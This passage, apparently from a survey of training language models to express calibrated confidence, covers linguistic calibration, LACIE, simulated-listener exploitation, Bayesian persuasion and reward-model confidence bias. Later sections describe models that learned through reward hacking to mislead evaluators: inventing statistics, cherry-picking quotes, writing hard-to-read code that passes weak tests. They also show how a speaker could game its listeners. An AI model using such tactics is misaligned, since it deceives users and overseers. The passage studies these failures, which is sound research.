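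Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, define calibration by what a reader can do with a text. A model is linguistically calibrated for a given reader if its texts enable that reader to make calibrated forecasts on related questions. They trained Llama 2 7B on trivia questions, each of which Claude 2 first turned into a request for a paragraph. The question of which classic book has a boy hiding in a barrel of apples, for example, became a request to write a paragraph about that book. The training has three steps:

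1. The untrained model writes eight paragraphs in answer to the same request. Claude 2 merges them into one, adding statements of confidence that reflect how often each claim appeared. Llama 2 then trains on 10,000 of these summaries, so that it learns to write in one go what would otherwise take eight samples.
2. Claude 2 reads paragraphs by the newly trained model, lists the answers that each one offers to the original question, and gives each answer a probability. Two smaller models learn to imitate these readings. Together they form the *surrogate reader*, which is much cheaper to run than Claude.
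3. In reinforcement learning on 40,000 further questions, the model writes a paragraph, the surrogate reader forecasts the answer from it, and the model receives the log score of that forecast.

Leaving out a constant, the full reward is

ln(b for the true answer) − 5 × |1 − sum of all b's| − 0.1 × ln(π/π₀)

Here π is the probability the model now assigns to the text it wrote, and π₀ is the probability it assigned to the same text before reinforcement learning.

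The first term is a belief-accuracy reward. Unlike the rewards in earlier sections, it covers every possible answer, not only the one the model prefers. Suppose a paragraph about the bridge leads the reader to assign a probability of 0.7 to 1931, 0.2 to 1932 and 0.1 to 1930. The model gets −0.36 if the bridge opened in 1931 and −1.61 if it opened in 1932. If the model writes that the bridge certainly opened in the year 3000, the reader assigns no probability to the true year, and the reward is about −9.2, the lowest value that the clipping allows. A deliberate error is therefore the worst option, so the reward needs no separate term for correctness. It also encourages the model to name alternatives. For example, the paragraph on the boy in the barrel gives *Treasure Island* 75%, *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* 15%, *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* 5% and any other book 5%.

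The second term is needed because the surrogate reader estimates the probability of each answer separately, so the total can exceed 1. Without this term, the model could learn to write texts that make the surrogate reader nearly certain of several answers. Doubling every probability would raise the log score by 0.69, but the second term would subtract 5 if the total had been 1. Band and colleagues prove that any weight above 1 on this term makes the rule strictly proper again.

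The third term penalizes drift from the starting model, to discourage texts that score well only because of quirks in the surrogate reader. Making a text 1,000 times as probable as it was under the starting model lowers the reward by 0.69, as much as halving the reader's probability for the true answer.

This penalty also weakens the incentive to be precise. At the optimum, the model's odds of choosing one text over another are the starting odds multiplied by e^(10d), where d is the difference in their average scores. For a question with two possible answers and a credence of 0.7, a text that leaves the reader at 0.75 scores only 0.006 worse than one that leaves the reader at 0.7, so the odds between them change by a factor of about 1.07. For a text that leaves the reader at 0.9, the factor is about 4.6. Training can therefore correct large errors in the reader's belief, but small errors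 depend mostly on which texts the starting model was already likely to produce.

Band and colleagues call the last step decision-based, although no one makes a decision during training. They judged it too difficult to trace real decisions back to a text, so they score forecasts and rely on a theorem that connects forecasts to decisions. In the theorem, a user either gives the most probable answer, with a loss of 1 if it is wrong, or says "I don't know", with a smaller fixed loss. If the user's top probabilities are calibrated, no cut-off for answering does better than the one that takes those probabilities at face value, and the user can work out the average loss in advance. The guarantee is limited, because it also holds for a reader whose confidence always equals the model's average accuracy.

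### Results with simulated and human readers

The main comparison is with a version of Llama 2 that Band and colleagues trained on the same questions, using reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. They also tested the model after the first step, when it had learned from the summaries but received no rewards. Each cell gives accuracy, then the ECE of the reader's forecasts.

| Test | Reader | Trained for correctness | Summaries only | Full method |
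|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Claude 2 | 63.3%, 0.37 | 61.0%, 0.17 | 64.7%, 0.11 |
| TriviaQA | People | 59.6%, 0.40 | 57.4%, 0.16 | 60.1%, 0.12 |
| School and college science | Claude 2 | 56.1%, 0.44 | 54.9%, 0.31 | 56.9%, 0.21 |
| Biomedical questions | Claude 2 | 38.0%, 0.62 | 38.5%, 0.39 | 38.9%, 0.34 |
| Biographies, by claim | Claude 2 | 39.9%, 0.60 | 44.5%, 0.30 | 46.8%, 0.27 |

The full method did best on every test, and on TriviaQA the results with people closely match those with Claude. Most of the fall in ECE came from the summaries, before any reward was used. The comparison with the correctness-trained model also slightly favors the full method. That model's answers contain no expressions of doubt, so Band and colleagues set the simulated reader's confidence in them to 1, which makes the model's ECE equal to its error rate. Adding "I'm 63% sure" to every answer would have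 brought its ECE on TriviaQA close to zero. Their plots are better evidence, because they show that the confidence of the trained model's readers varies widely and that accuracy rises with it. They report no AUROC, so it is hard to say how much resolution the training added.

The model wrote biographies of 500 people from Wikipedia, a task it had never trained on. Claude 2 split each text into claims and checked them against Wikipedia. It took percentages as written and converted words using a short list from an older study, in which "likely" means 0.75 and "possible" 0.3. Calibration carried over to some extent, though an ECE of 0.27 is still poor. Accuracy also rose, which Band and colleagues attribute to less precise claims. A reward on the truth of each claim would encourage vagueness, as an earlier section explained. Here the reward covered only one question per paragraph, so the model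 could fill the rest of the text with safe remarks. The *Treasure Island* paragraph, for instance, ends with a statement that the model is certain the tale has become beloved.

The human readers were selected from 117 crowdworkers. Of these, 32 passed a first test, and the best 15 in a second test did the main work. Band and colleagues told them to read the paragraphs literally and ignore what they already knew. They later removed the answers of five readers whose agreement with Claude had fallen sharply. Those five may have stopped paying attention, but removing people who disagree with the simulated reader also makes the human and simulated results look more alike. The experiment shows that careful people who read literally can extract the probabilities from the text, but not what ordinary users would believe.

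### LACIE

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' method, LACIE (listener-aware calibration for implicit and explicit confidence), uses a listener that only accepts or rejects an answer. Mistral-7B writes ten responses to each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions. A second copy of the model plays the listener, with instructions to pretend to know nothing about the world and to accept whatever sounds confident. The listener returns a probability of accepting each response, and the response counts as accepted if this probability is above 0.66, the median in the training data.

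Telling the listener to ignore its prior knowledge did not work well by itself. When the speaker and the listener were the same model, the listener accepted most responses, apparently because it would have given the same answers. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues therefore replaced the answer with a placeholder wherever it appeared in the text. The listener sees only that someone is "100% sure" that a blank wrote *Paradise Lost*, and has to decide from the phrasing whether to accept the answer.

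Each response is right or wrong, and accepted or rejected. The method ranks the four combinations as follows:

- Best, and equally good: right and accepted, or wrong and rejected
- Next: right but rejected
- Worst: wrong but accepted

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues built 13,785 pairs of responses, with one response in each pair ranked above the other. They trained the speaker on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the higher-ranked response more probable relative to the lower-ranked one without using a separate reward model.

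The ranking contains an oddity. A wrong answer that the listener rejects ranks above a right answer that the listener rejects, and level with a right answer that the listener accepts. The instructions for the later human test put points on the same ranking: 1 for each of the best outcomes, −0.5 for rejecting a right answer and −1 for accepting a wrong one. Under these points, an answer with credence p earns on average

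2p − 1 if accepted

1 − 1.5p if rejected

It is therefore better for the listener to accept if p is above 4/7, or about 0.57. The answer "1931", with a credence of 0.7, earns an expected 0.4 if accepted and −0.05 if rejected. But a deliberately wrong answer that the listener rejects earns 1, so the ranking can be hacked in the same way as the Brier score alone.

The trained models did not collapse into deliberate errors. When Mistral-7B gave an answer, it was right 59% of the time before training and 60% after. The likely reason is that DPO used a fixed set of responses written before training began. The model had no chance to try making deliberate errors and be rewarded for them, as it would in reinforcement learning with fresh responses.

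LACIE's points also don't require a calibrated belief. As in the umbrella example, a listener who accepts or rejects faces a single bet, so the ranking doesn't reward distinguishing a credence of 0.6 from one of 0.99.

### Results with the simulated listener

The table shows results for four speakers on 1,000 new TriviaQA questions. The middle rows show, for comparison, models that were trained to prefer right answers to wrong ones without a listener. AUROC and ECE are computed from the listener's probability of accepting an answer, and precision is the share of accepted answers that were right.

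| Speaker | Training | AUROC | ECE | Precision | No answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 1% |
| | Correctness | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 9% |
| | LACIE | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 25% |
| Llama3-70B | None | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 13% |
| | Correctness | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 12% |
| | LACIE | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 33% |
| Llama3-8B, chat | None | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 3% |
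| | Correctness | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 9% |
| | LACIE | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 8% |
| Llama3-70B, chat | None | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 2% |
| | Correctness | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 5% |
| | LACIE | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 5% |

The rise in AUROC matters more than the fall in ECE because it means the listener can now use the phrasing to help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which it could barely do before training. For the chat version of Llama3-8B, however, training for correctness did nearly as well as LACIE on these measures. The listener's main benefit there was accepting 83% of the right answers instead of 56%.

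Much of the change in the base models came from declining to answer, which no training example had demonstrated. The models tended to decline questions they had answered less accurately before training. The original Mistral-7B had been right on 33% of the questions that the trained version declined, compared with 62% of the others. For Llama3-70B the figures were 47% and 64%, so it gave up nearly as many right answers as wrong ones.

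The training also carried over to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The share of Mistral-7B's answers that a judging model rated truthful rose from 27% to 55%, compared with 39% after training for correctness. Informativeness fell from 99% to 90%, partly because "I don't know" counts as uninformative.

### The human test

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then recruited five people online and showed them answers from the original and the trained Mistral-7B to 100 questions. The original model had answered 50 of the questions correctly. The researchers excluded every item where the participant knew the answer.

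| | Original model | LACIE |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 79 | 78 |
| Right, accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right, rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong, accepted | 32 | 17 |
| All other rejections | 10 | 24 |

False acceptances fell from 32 to 17, while acceptances of right answers hardly changed. People accepted 76% of the original model's failures and 41% of the trained model's. This is good evidence that the effect extends to human listeners, but its size is uncertain. With so few items, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 55 percentage points, and that range doesn't account for the individual habits of the five people. Some of the drop may also come from responses that gave no answer to accept.

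The test conditions also favored the method. Participants played a trivia game with a "teammate" and read in the instructions that accepting a wrong answer was penalized twice as heavily as rejecting a right one. People who are just looking something up may be less wary of wrong answers.

### What the two rewards leave open

Neither reward requires the text to state the model's credence. Band and colleagues' reward is the same for any wording that leaves the surrogate reader with a credence of 0.7, and LACIE rewards any text that gets a right answer accepted. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues sorted 100 responses without knowing which model had written each one. They found that the trained model hedged more and sometimes declined to answer, but also added more detail. When it was right, it sometimes took on an authoritative tone. For example, when asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor,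 it gave "Pearl Harbor. Duh." as its rationale for answering December with 100% confidence.

Tone and detail can be honest signals if they track how likely the answer is to be right, and they did so better after LACIE training. But the method checks only the extracted answer, so a right answer supported by an invented memory ranks as high as one supported by a real source. A user who treats the detail as evidence would be relying on something the training never tested.

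The two methods stayed quite close to honest reporting because of how they set up their listeners. Band and colleagues' reader takes "75%" to mean 75%, which makes it nearly a face-value listener, for which the belief-accuracy reward and the report-scored reward coincide. LACIE's listener doesn't see the answer and is instructed not to use its own knowledge, so it mainly measures how confident the text sounds. Neither experiment therefore tested cases where the two rewards differ, such as when a reader discounts what chatbots say.

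The experiments also excluded readers who had their own evidence. A listener that ignores its own knowledge learns nothing from the model's reasons except how confident the model is.

### Exploiting a fixed listener

A simulated listener is a model with its own errors, and training can teach the speaker to exploit them. In this kind of *over-optimization*, the reward keeps rising because the speaker has adapted to peculiarities of the listener that people don't share. Suppose the simulated listener takes the phrase "based on my understanding" to mean 90% confidence, while people take it to mean nothing in particular. The speaker could then use the phrase whenever its credence is 0.9. The listener's beliefs would be perfectly calibrated, but people would learn nothing about the speaker's confidence from the phrase.

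*Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2021) reports an extreme case in a simpler game. The speaker saw three images of coloured shapes and had to describe one so that a listener could pick it out. The listener had learned from ordinary descriptions such as "blue circle" and did not change while the speaker trained. The speaker could use either the game's 15 words or the 51,000 word pieces of GPT-2's vocabulary.

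| Vocabulary | Success with the training listener | Success with a new listener | Words from the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 words | 90% | 80% | 100% |
| 51,000 word pieces | 94% | 36% | 1% |

With the large vocabulary, the speaker invented strings that worked almost every time on its own listener. Another listener with the same kind of training did little better than chance (33%) on them. Wang and colleagues traced the problem to the listener's calibration. The speaker's listener had never seen such strings but interpreted them with near certainty, and the speaker found the ones that happened to point to the right image.

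The remedy was a population of listeners, each with different training data and a different random starting point. The speaker's reward depends on the average probability that they assign to the right image. Every listener assigns a high probability to the right image after "blue circle", so the average stays high. A nonsense string might lead one listener to assign 0.99 while the other 29 stay at chance, about a third each. The average is then 0.36, hardly better than if the speaker said nothing. With 30 listeners, the gap between training listeners and new ones closed, and the share of words from the game rose from 1% to 48%. Imitating a population by randomly switching off parts of a single listener, which takes less computation, did not help.

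Neither 2024 method used a population, although both had some protection against exploitation. Band and colleagues used the drift penalty and chose their final model using Claude's readings rather than the surrogate's. ECE was similar with Claude and with people, which suggests exploitation was at most a small problem. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues measured their simulated results with the same listener that had judged the training data, so those results alone can't rule out exploitation. Their human test is more reassuring, because precision rose by 15 percentage points with people and by 13 with the simulated listener.

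Using many simulated listeners protects only against errors they don't share. Thirty listeners built in the same way might all take percentages at face value, and averaging over them would not correct this. If the listeners are deliberately varied, a single text has to suit them all. Varying them also may not help, judging by a result from a neighbouring field. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained software agents with simulated users who passed on only part of what the agent needed to know. Agents trained with a mix that included these users served them no better than agents trained only with fully informative users.

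### When the listener learns too

Another problem arises if the listener trains along with the speaker. Suppose "fairly sure" starts out meaning about 0.7 to both. By chance, the speaker uses it for a while on answers with a credence of 0.9. The listener learns from the outcomes that "fairly sure" now means 0.9, which gives the speaker a reason to keep the phrase for such answers. The listener's beliefs soon become accurate again, so the reward is as high as before and gives the speaker no reason to return to the old meaning. A new reader who takes the phrase to mean 0.7 would be misled.

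*Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) describes how agents that invent names for objects come to share them. After each exchange, the listener associates the speaker's word more strongly with the intended object and less strongly with the others in the scene. The listener also becomes more likely to use that word when it speaks. A word first chosen by chance can therefore spread and become a convention. This is useful when agents have no language yet, but risky when an agent is supposed to use English.

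Keeping the listener fixed prevents the speaker and listener from drifting together, but still lets the speaker exploit the listener's mistakes. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) uses a fixed listener to represent a mature speaker and has the speaker represent a language learner, so the listener can't adopt the learner's innovations. Wang and colleagues also used fixed listeners, and their speaker still ended up producing nonsense.

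Another approach trains both the speaker and the listener but ties the speaker's words to something outside their game. *Direct Preference Optimization for Adaptive Concept-based Explanations* (2025) alternates between updating the speaker and the listener, and the speaker's preferences include a term for whether each statement fits independent evidence, such as an image caption. For confidence reports, a public table of probability words and their meanings could serve the same purpose.

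Drift could also occur after training, because human listeners learn too. If a company regularly retrained a model on its users' reactions, those users would gradually get used to how it expresses doubt, and the next round of training would build on what they had learned. New users would then have to learn what the model's expressions of doubt mean, which regular users would already know.

### Replications and newer models

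Li and colleagues came closest to replicating LACIE when they compared ConfTuner with it. They retrained three newer models with LACIE, using HotpotQA instead of TriviaQA, and asked the models to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. The figures are averages over five datasets.

| Model | Measure | Untrained | LACIE | ConfTuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | ECE | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
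| | AUROC | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ECE | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| | AUROC | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Ministral-8B | ECE | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| | AUROC | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

LACIE modestly helped all three models. But when the models had to say "high", "medium" or "low" instead of a percentage, LACIE's AUROC was slightly lower than the untrained model's for Llama and Qwen. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LACIE because it trains the whole message to guide a listener, and Li and colleagues scored only the stated confidence.

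Another of their tests comes closer to measuring belief. They asked the Llama version of ConfTuner to express its uncertainty in its own words, and had GPT-4o estimate the confidence those words implied. The average ECE of GPT-4o's estimates was 0.15, against 0.19 for the untrained model, and AUROC was 0.68 against 0.62. So a simulated reader got better information from a model trained only on scored percentages. For readers who take wording literally, training may not need to include a listener.

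Several later methods also train the confidence that the model states, including RLCR and DCPO, which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) score the confidence stated for each sentence of a longer text. On short biographies, the Brier score of Llama-3-8B's sentence scores improved from 0.21 to about 0.10. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues left linguistic calibration out of their comparisons because confidence expressed within sentences is hard to evaluate automatically. This difficulty is a practical reason for the shift towards numbers, but the omission means that their results don't show which approach informs readers better.

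*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and Yu, 2026) treats a phrase such as "probably" as a distribution of probabilities that different readers might perceive, and measures how surprised those readers would be by the truth. It uses this to rewrite finished answers, without training the model that wrote them. The approach allows for disagreement among readers, unlike Band and colleagues' method, which uses a single surrogate reader.

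The sizes of the 2024 effects probably don't carry over to current models. In Band and colleagues' comparisons, GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.21 on the biographies when asked to state its uncertainty without additional training, better than the trained Llama 2's 0.27. LACIE's average gain in AUROC was 21 percentage points for base models but 13 for chat models, which are closer to what people use. LACIE's acceptance threshold would also need to change. Because the threshold is the median, half of all training responses count as rejected. If a model is right 90% of the time, at least 40% of its responses would be correct but count as rejected.

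The lessons about incentives depend less on the model. A fixed listener with exploitable errors is a greater risk when the speaker is more capable, because the speaker can find more of those errors. Better language models don't automatically make better simulated listeners. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) found that how well a model judges language in context does not generally predict how well it produces language on the same items. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) compared models as speakers and as listeners across 12 situations. As listeners, several models, including Qwen models and Claude Haiku, matched a sentence to situations in which they would have said something else as speakers. A simulated listener that is a copy of the speaker may therefore misinterpret the speaker's statements.

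A more promising approach is to train simulated listeners on data from people. *MIMESIS* (2026) builds simulated users from real conversations and notes that chat logs generally omit how people interpreted the replies. It partly fills this gap with a dataset in which users reported their reactions. A belief-accuracy reward would also need data on how likely each person thought the answer was to be correct after reading it. Steyvers and colleagues' 301 participants gave about 12,000 such judgements, which may be too few to train a good listener but would be enough to test one.

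## When rewarding usefulness becomes rewarding persuasion

Collecting judgements like these takes work, because someone has to ask each reader how likely the answer seemed. Developers often already have records of what readers do next, such as accepting a suggestion, buying a product or rating a reply, and can use those to reward the model instead.

### The listener's own payoff

Suppose the user wants the bridge's opening year for a brass plaque. Compared with ordering nothing, a plaque with the right year is worth 0.4 to the user and a plaque with the wrong year costs 0.6. If the answer is right with probability p, ordering brings an average of

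0.4p − 0.6(1 − p) = p − 0.6

so the user should order if b is at least 0.6. A *decision reward* pays the model whatever the user gains. For an answer with a credence of 0.62, it works out like this:

| Induced belief | What the user does | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Orders nothing | 0 |
| 0.62 | Orders | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | Orders | 0.02 |

Like the loss in the umbrella example, this reward is proper but not strictly proper, though it scores b instead of r. A model trained on this one decision could earn the full reward with two phrases, "certainly" for every credence above 0.6 and "no idea" for every credence below it. The user with the plaque loses nothing, but a second reader who should act only above 0.9 and takes "certainly" literally would act on the 0.62 answer and lose 0.28 on average.

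This reward also requires the model to compensate less for the listener than the belief-accuracy reward does. The discounting listener from the opening example, who moves every number halfway towards 0.5, orders only after a report of at least 0.7. The model therefore has to overstate credences between 0.6 and 0.7. For all other credences, the honest number is among the best reports, even though it leaves the listener with a somewhat inaccurate belief.

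The reward again depends on the degree of belief if the developer rewards many decisions with different thresholds, because a mixture of thresholds that leaves no gaps between 0 and 1 makes a strictly proper rule. With thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1, inducing a belief of 0.99 instead of 0.62 lowers the average reward by 0.37²/2, or about 0.07. If the training decisions have thresholds only at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, beliefs of 0.62 and 0.79 still receive the same reward.

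### When approval stands in for the payoff

In the plaque example, the user may not find out for years that the date is wrong, but the developer wants to train the model this week. The obvious alternative to waiting is to ask the user right away how useful the answer was.

At that moment the user can judge only by b, the probability they assign to the answer being correct. They expect to gain b − 0.6 from ordering, which is 0.02 when b is 0.62 and 0.39 when b is 0.99. The true average gain is 0.02 in both cases. The rating therefore rises with the user's confidence, whether or not the answer is correct. By measuring usefulness earlier, the developer has rewarded persuasion without intending to.

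A cruder version of the same thing gives the model 1 if the user orders and 0 otherwise. This is an *influence reward*, which rewards a particular belief, action or approval regardless of the truth. If the listener takes reports at face value, any report of 0.6 or more gets the full reward, whether p is 0.62 or 0.05. If the reward instead rises smoothly with b, as the rating does above 0.6, the best report is always 1. An influence reward depends on r but not on p, unlike the standard reward for correctness, which doesn't depend on r.

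Yet the two kinds of reward can be hard to tell apart in practice. When p is above 0.6, the user's payoff and the number of orders both favour getting the user to order, and they conflict only when p is below 0.6. A developer who tests the trained model on questions it mostly gets right will see good decisions and high approval, but can't tell from those results whether training strengthened usefulness or persuasion.

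### The prosecutor's investigation

A listener who knows that the speaker wants acceptance won't take "certainly" at face value. That limits the speaker's influence but doesn't remove it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction every time. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but must by law report the results in full.

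Here is what happens to 100 defendants:

| Investigation | Convictions | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Fully revealing | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Best for the prosecutor | 60 | 30 | 70 |

The prosecutor's best investigation points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. It clears the other 40. Of the 60 defendants it points to, 30 are guilty, which is exactly enough for the judge to convict.

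No investigation can bring the judge's belief to 0.5 or higher in more than 60% of cases. By Bayes' rule, the judge's final beliefs must average 0.3, the starting value. If a share x of cases ends with a belief of at least 0.5, the average is at least 0.5x, so x can't exceed 0.6.

The judge understands all this and still gains nothing from the investigation, because acquitting everyone would also have been right 70 times. Yet the judge's beliefs, 0.5 in sixty cases and 0 in forty, are perfectly calibrated, and their Brier score of 0.15 is better than the 0.21 for believing 0.3 every time. So a developer who checked only whether listeners' beliefs are calibrated would find nothing wrong with this prosecutor. A reward for accurate beliefs would be higher for full disclosure than for this investigation, because full disclosure brings the Brier score down to 0.

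The prosecutor's policy can also be applied by a model that gives 100 answers and knows which 30 are right. The model says "sure" about 60 answers and "unsure" about the other 40, which are all wrong. Half of the "sure" answers are right, which is just often enough for the listener to accept them. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the pattern in the hedged answers is general: whenever the listener takes the action the speaker likes least, the listener is certain that it's the correct one. If a model's hedges are very reliable but its confident answers are barely reliable enough to accept, that would suggest an influence reward was used with listeners who know the model well.

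Real listeners don't follow Bayes' rule exactly, and their errors sometimes protect them. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes several standard models of these errors. In one, the listener moves only part of the way from the old belief to the correct new one. Suppose the judge moves three quarters of the way. The prosecutor then needs stronger evidence, enough to justify a belief of about 0.57, to bring the judge to 0.5. As a result, the prosecutor gets about 53 convictions instead of 60, and the judge is right about 77 times instead of 70.

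### Cheap talk and commitment

The example depends on the prosecutor having to report the results of the investigation honestly. A prosecutor who could simply announce "guilty" would do so every time, so the announcement would carry no information and the judge would acquit everyone.

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if sending it brings no direct penalty or reward and the listener can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that in equilibrium, when the speaker's and listener's interests only partly agree, the speaker in effect reports only which of several intervals the truth lies in.

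Even a small bias can remove most of a scale's distinctions in this way. Suppose the model's credences are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the listener wants an accurate belief, and the model's reward is highest when the listener's belief is 0.1 above the model's credence. If the model simply added 0.1 to every number, the listener would learn to subtract it, and the model would then have to add more. With a bias of this size, a stable arrangement can have at most two distinct messages. The most informative one uses "low" for credences under 0.3 and "high" for the rest, which the listener takes to mean 0.15 and 0.65. When the model's credence is exactly 0.3, its reward is highest if the listener believes 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so both messages earn the same reward.

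Stated confidence is a natural case of cheap talk, because a user can't look up p. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with a second tradition in economics, in which speakers can withhold information but can't lie because the listener can verify what they say. Evidence, such as a link to a source that the user can open, fits this second tradition.

In one respect, a trained model resembles the committed prosecutor more than the cheap talker, because its parameters are fixed after release and it applies the same rule to every user. Kamenica and Gentzkow compare such cases to a school with a coarse grading policy or an agency with a set procedure for rating hospitals. But their argument also requires that the listener know the rule and that the speaker choose it based on how informed listeners will respond.

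Reinforcement learning doesn't normally choose a rule that way. It scores one response at a time and treats the listener's reactions as fixed. If the listener accepts "sure" answers more often than "unsure" ones, updates make "sure" more probable whether the answer is right or wrong, without accounting for the trust the word will lose. If a simulated listener never changes, the model ends up where it would with a listener who takes its reports at face value, but if the listener learns, "sure" eventually stops indicating whether an answer is right.

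A developer could get closer to commitment by comparing whole models. It would publish how often each model is right when it says "sure", give users time to learn, and keep the model with the most acceptances. That process would favour the prosecutor's policy over constant certainty. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a speaker can't gain more from any other form of communication, so with a Bayesian judge and these numbers, no speaker can do better than 60%, however it is trained.

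A model can announce a policy without following it. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models describe their own reliability inside the conversation. In one example, a car seller tells the buyer to assume that, if the car is bad, the seller lies about it 80% of the time and is honest 20% of the time, figures the buyer can put into Bayes' rule. When the models worked through such calculations openly, DeepSeek-V3.1 won acceptance in 98% of cases, against 58% for a simpler appeal. However, nothing holds the seller to those rates. The researchers chose them to make acceptance as likely as possible, so a fully suspicious buyer would treat them as just another unbacked claim.

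### Reward models that score confidence

In theory, an influence reward pushes stated confidence upwards if listeners respond to that confidence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model takes the listener's place. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how a confidence score alone affects the reward. They made two copies of each answer, attached a random score of 7 to 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other, and compared the rewards.

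ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3, compared copies of the same answer with high and low confidence scores attached. For answers that people had preferred, the high-confidence copy won 2,884 times and the low-confidence copy 89 times. For answers that people had rejected, the high-confidence copy still won 87% of the time. When the researchers gave the worse answer of each pair high confidence and the better one low confidence, ArmoRM favoured the worse answer in 59% of pairs, up from 8% with no scores attached. A second model, Tulu 2, showed a much weaker bias, with the high-confidence copy winning about 60% of the time for both preferred and rejected answers.

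The researchers did no training in this part of the work. They then used reward models of this kind to train Llama3-8B with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The table shows their results averaged over six datasets, with the model reasoning step by step.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond imitation of examples | 58% | 0.35 | 0.57 |
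| PPO, no confidence requested | 64% | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| PPO, confidence requested in some prompts | 64% | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| PPO, corrected reward model | 66% | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| PPO, corrected reward calculation | 66% | 0.21 | 0.58 |

Under ordinary PPO, this model's average accuracy rose and its ECE fell, although Leng and colleagues describe ordinary PPO as harmful to calibration. The harm appears in the third row, where the biased reward model was given stated confidences during training. If all of the calibration error is overconfidence, average stated confidence is accuracy plus ECE, or about 0.99 in that row compared with 0.93 at the start. On an object-counting task, the model's ECE equalled its error rate and its AUROC was 0.50, which is what a model gets by reporting a confidence of 10 out of 10 every time. The same training left Mistral-7B's average ECE almost unchanged, so the reward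 model's bias doesn't always worsen calibration.

The two corrections work without any answer key. The first retrains the reward model to score high confidence above low on preferred answers and below it on rejected ones. The second removes the stated confidence before scoring, compares the score with a running average, and then pays

score + 2 × (score − average) × (s − 0.5)

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. This helped the most with Llama, but it is a straight line in s. Its best report is therefore 1 for a response that should score above average and 0 for one that should score below, like the linear rule that pays r or 1 − r. Longer training might well have made the reports more extreme. The score is also still a prediction of approval, so the confidence comes to track how well people would like the answer.

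### More approval with little more correctness

A model can become more convincing without stating a number. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one 7B model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. No people took part in the reinforcement learning. The reward for answering questions came from a model of human judgements, either of similar arguments or of general chatbot replies. The reward for programming came from passing the two simplest available tests, because people who check code tend to write simple tests. The programming reward correlated more strongly with people's verdicts than true correctness did (0.59 against 0.49).

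Afterwards, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 computing students had ten minutes for each program. Correctness had barely improved.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts by evaluators | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judged arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
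| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators spent slightly more time on programs after the models were trained than before (558 seconds against 540), so they hadn't become lazier, but the models' output had changed. The trained models invented more convincing statistics, picked supporting quotations selectively and stopped contradicting themselves when defending a wrong answer. Their programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs passed. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set.

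As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the problem came from rewarding a substitute for truth, not from reinforcement learning itself.

The experiment measures verdicts better than beliefs. Evaluators chose a confidence level, but their bonus wasn't a proper scoring rule, as Wen and colleagues point out. For programs, a verdict with full confidence earned $9 if correct and $1 if wrong, a verdict at 75% confidence earned $4 if correct and $2 if wrong, and "unsure" earned $2. Someone with no idea would earn $5 on average by claiming certainty and $2 by admitting ignorance. So the study shows that more evaluators reached the wrong verdict, but not how far b moved. Evaluators also worked under time limits and would catch more errors with more time.

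### Training models to change beliefs

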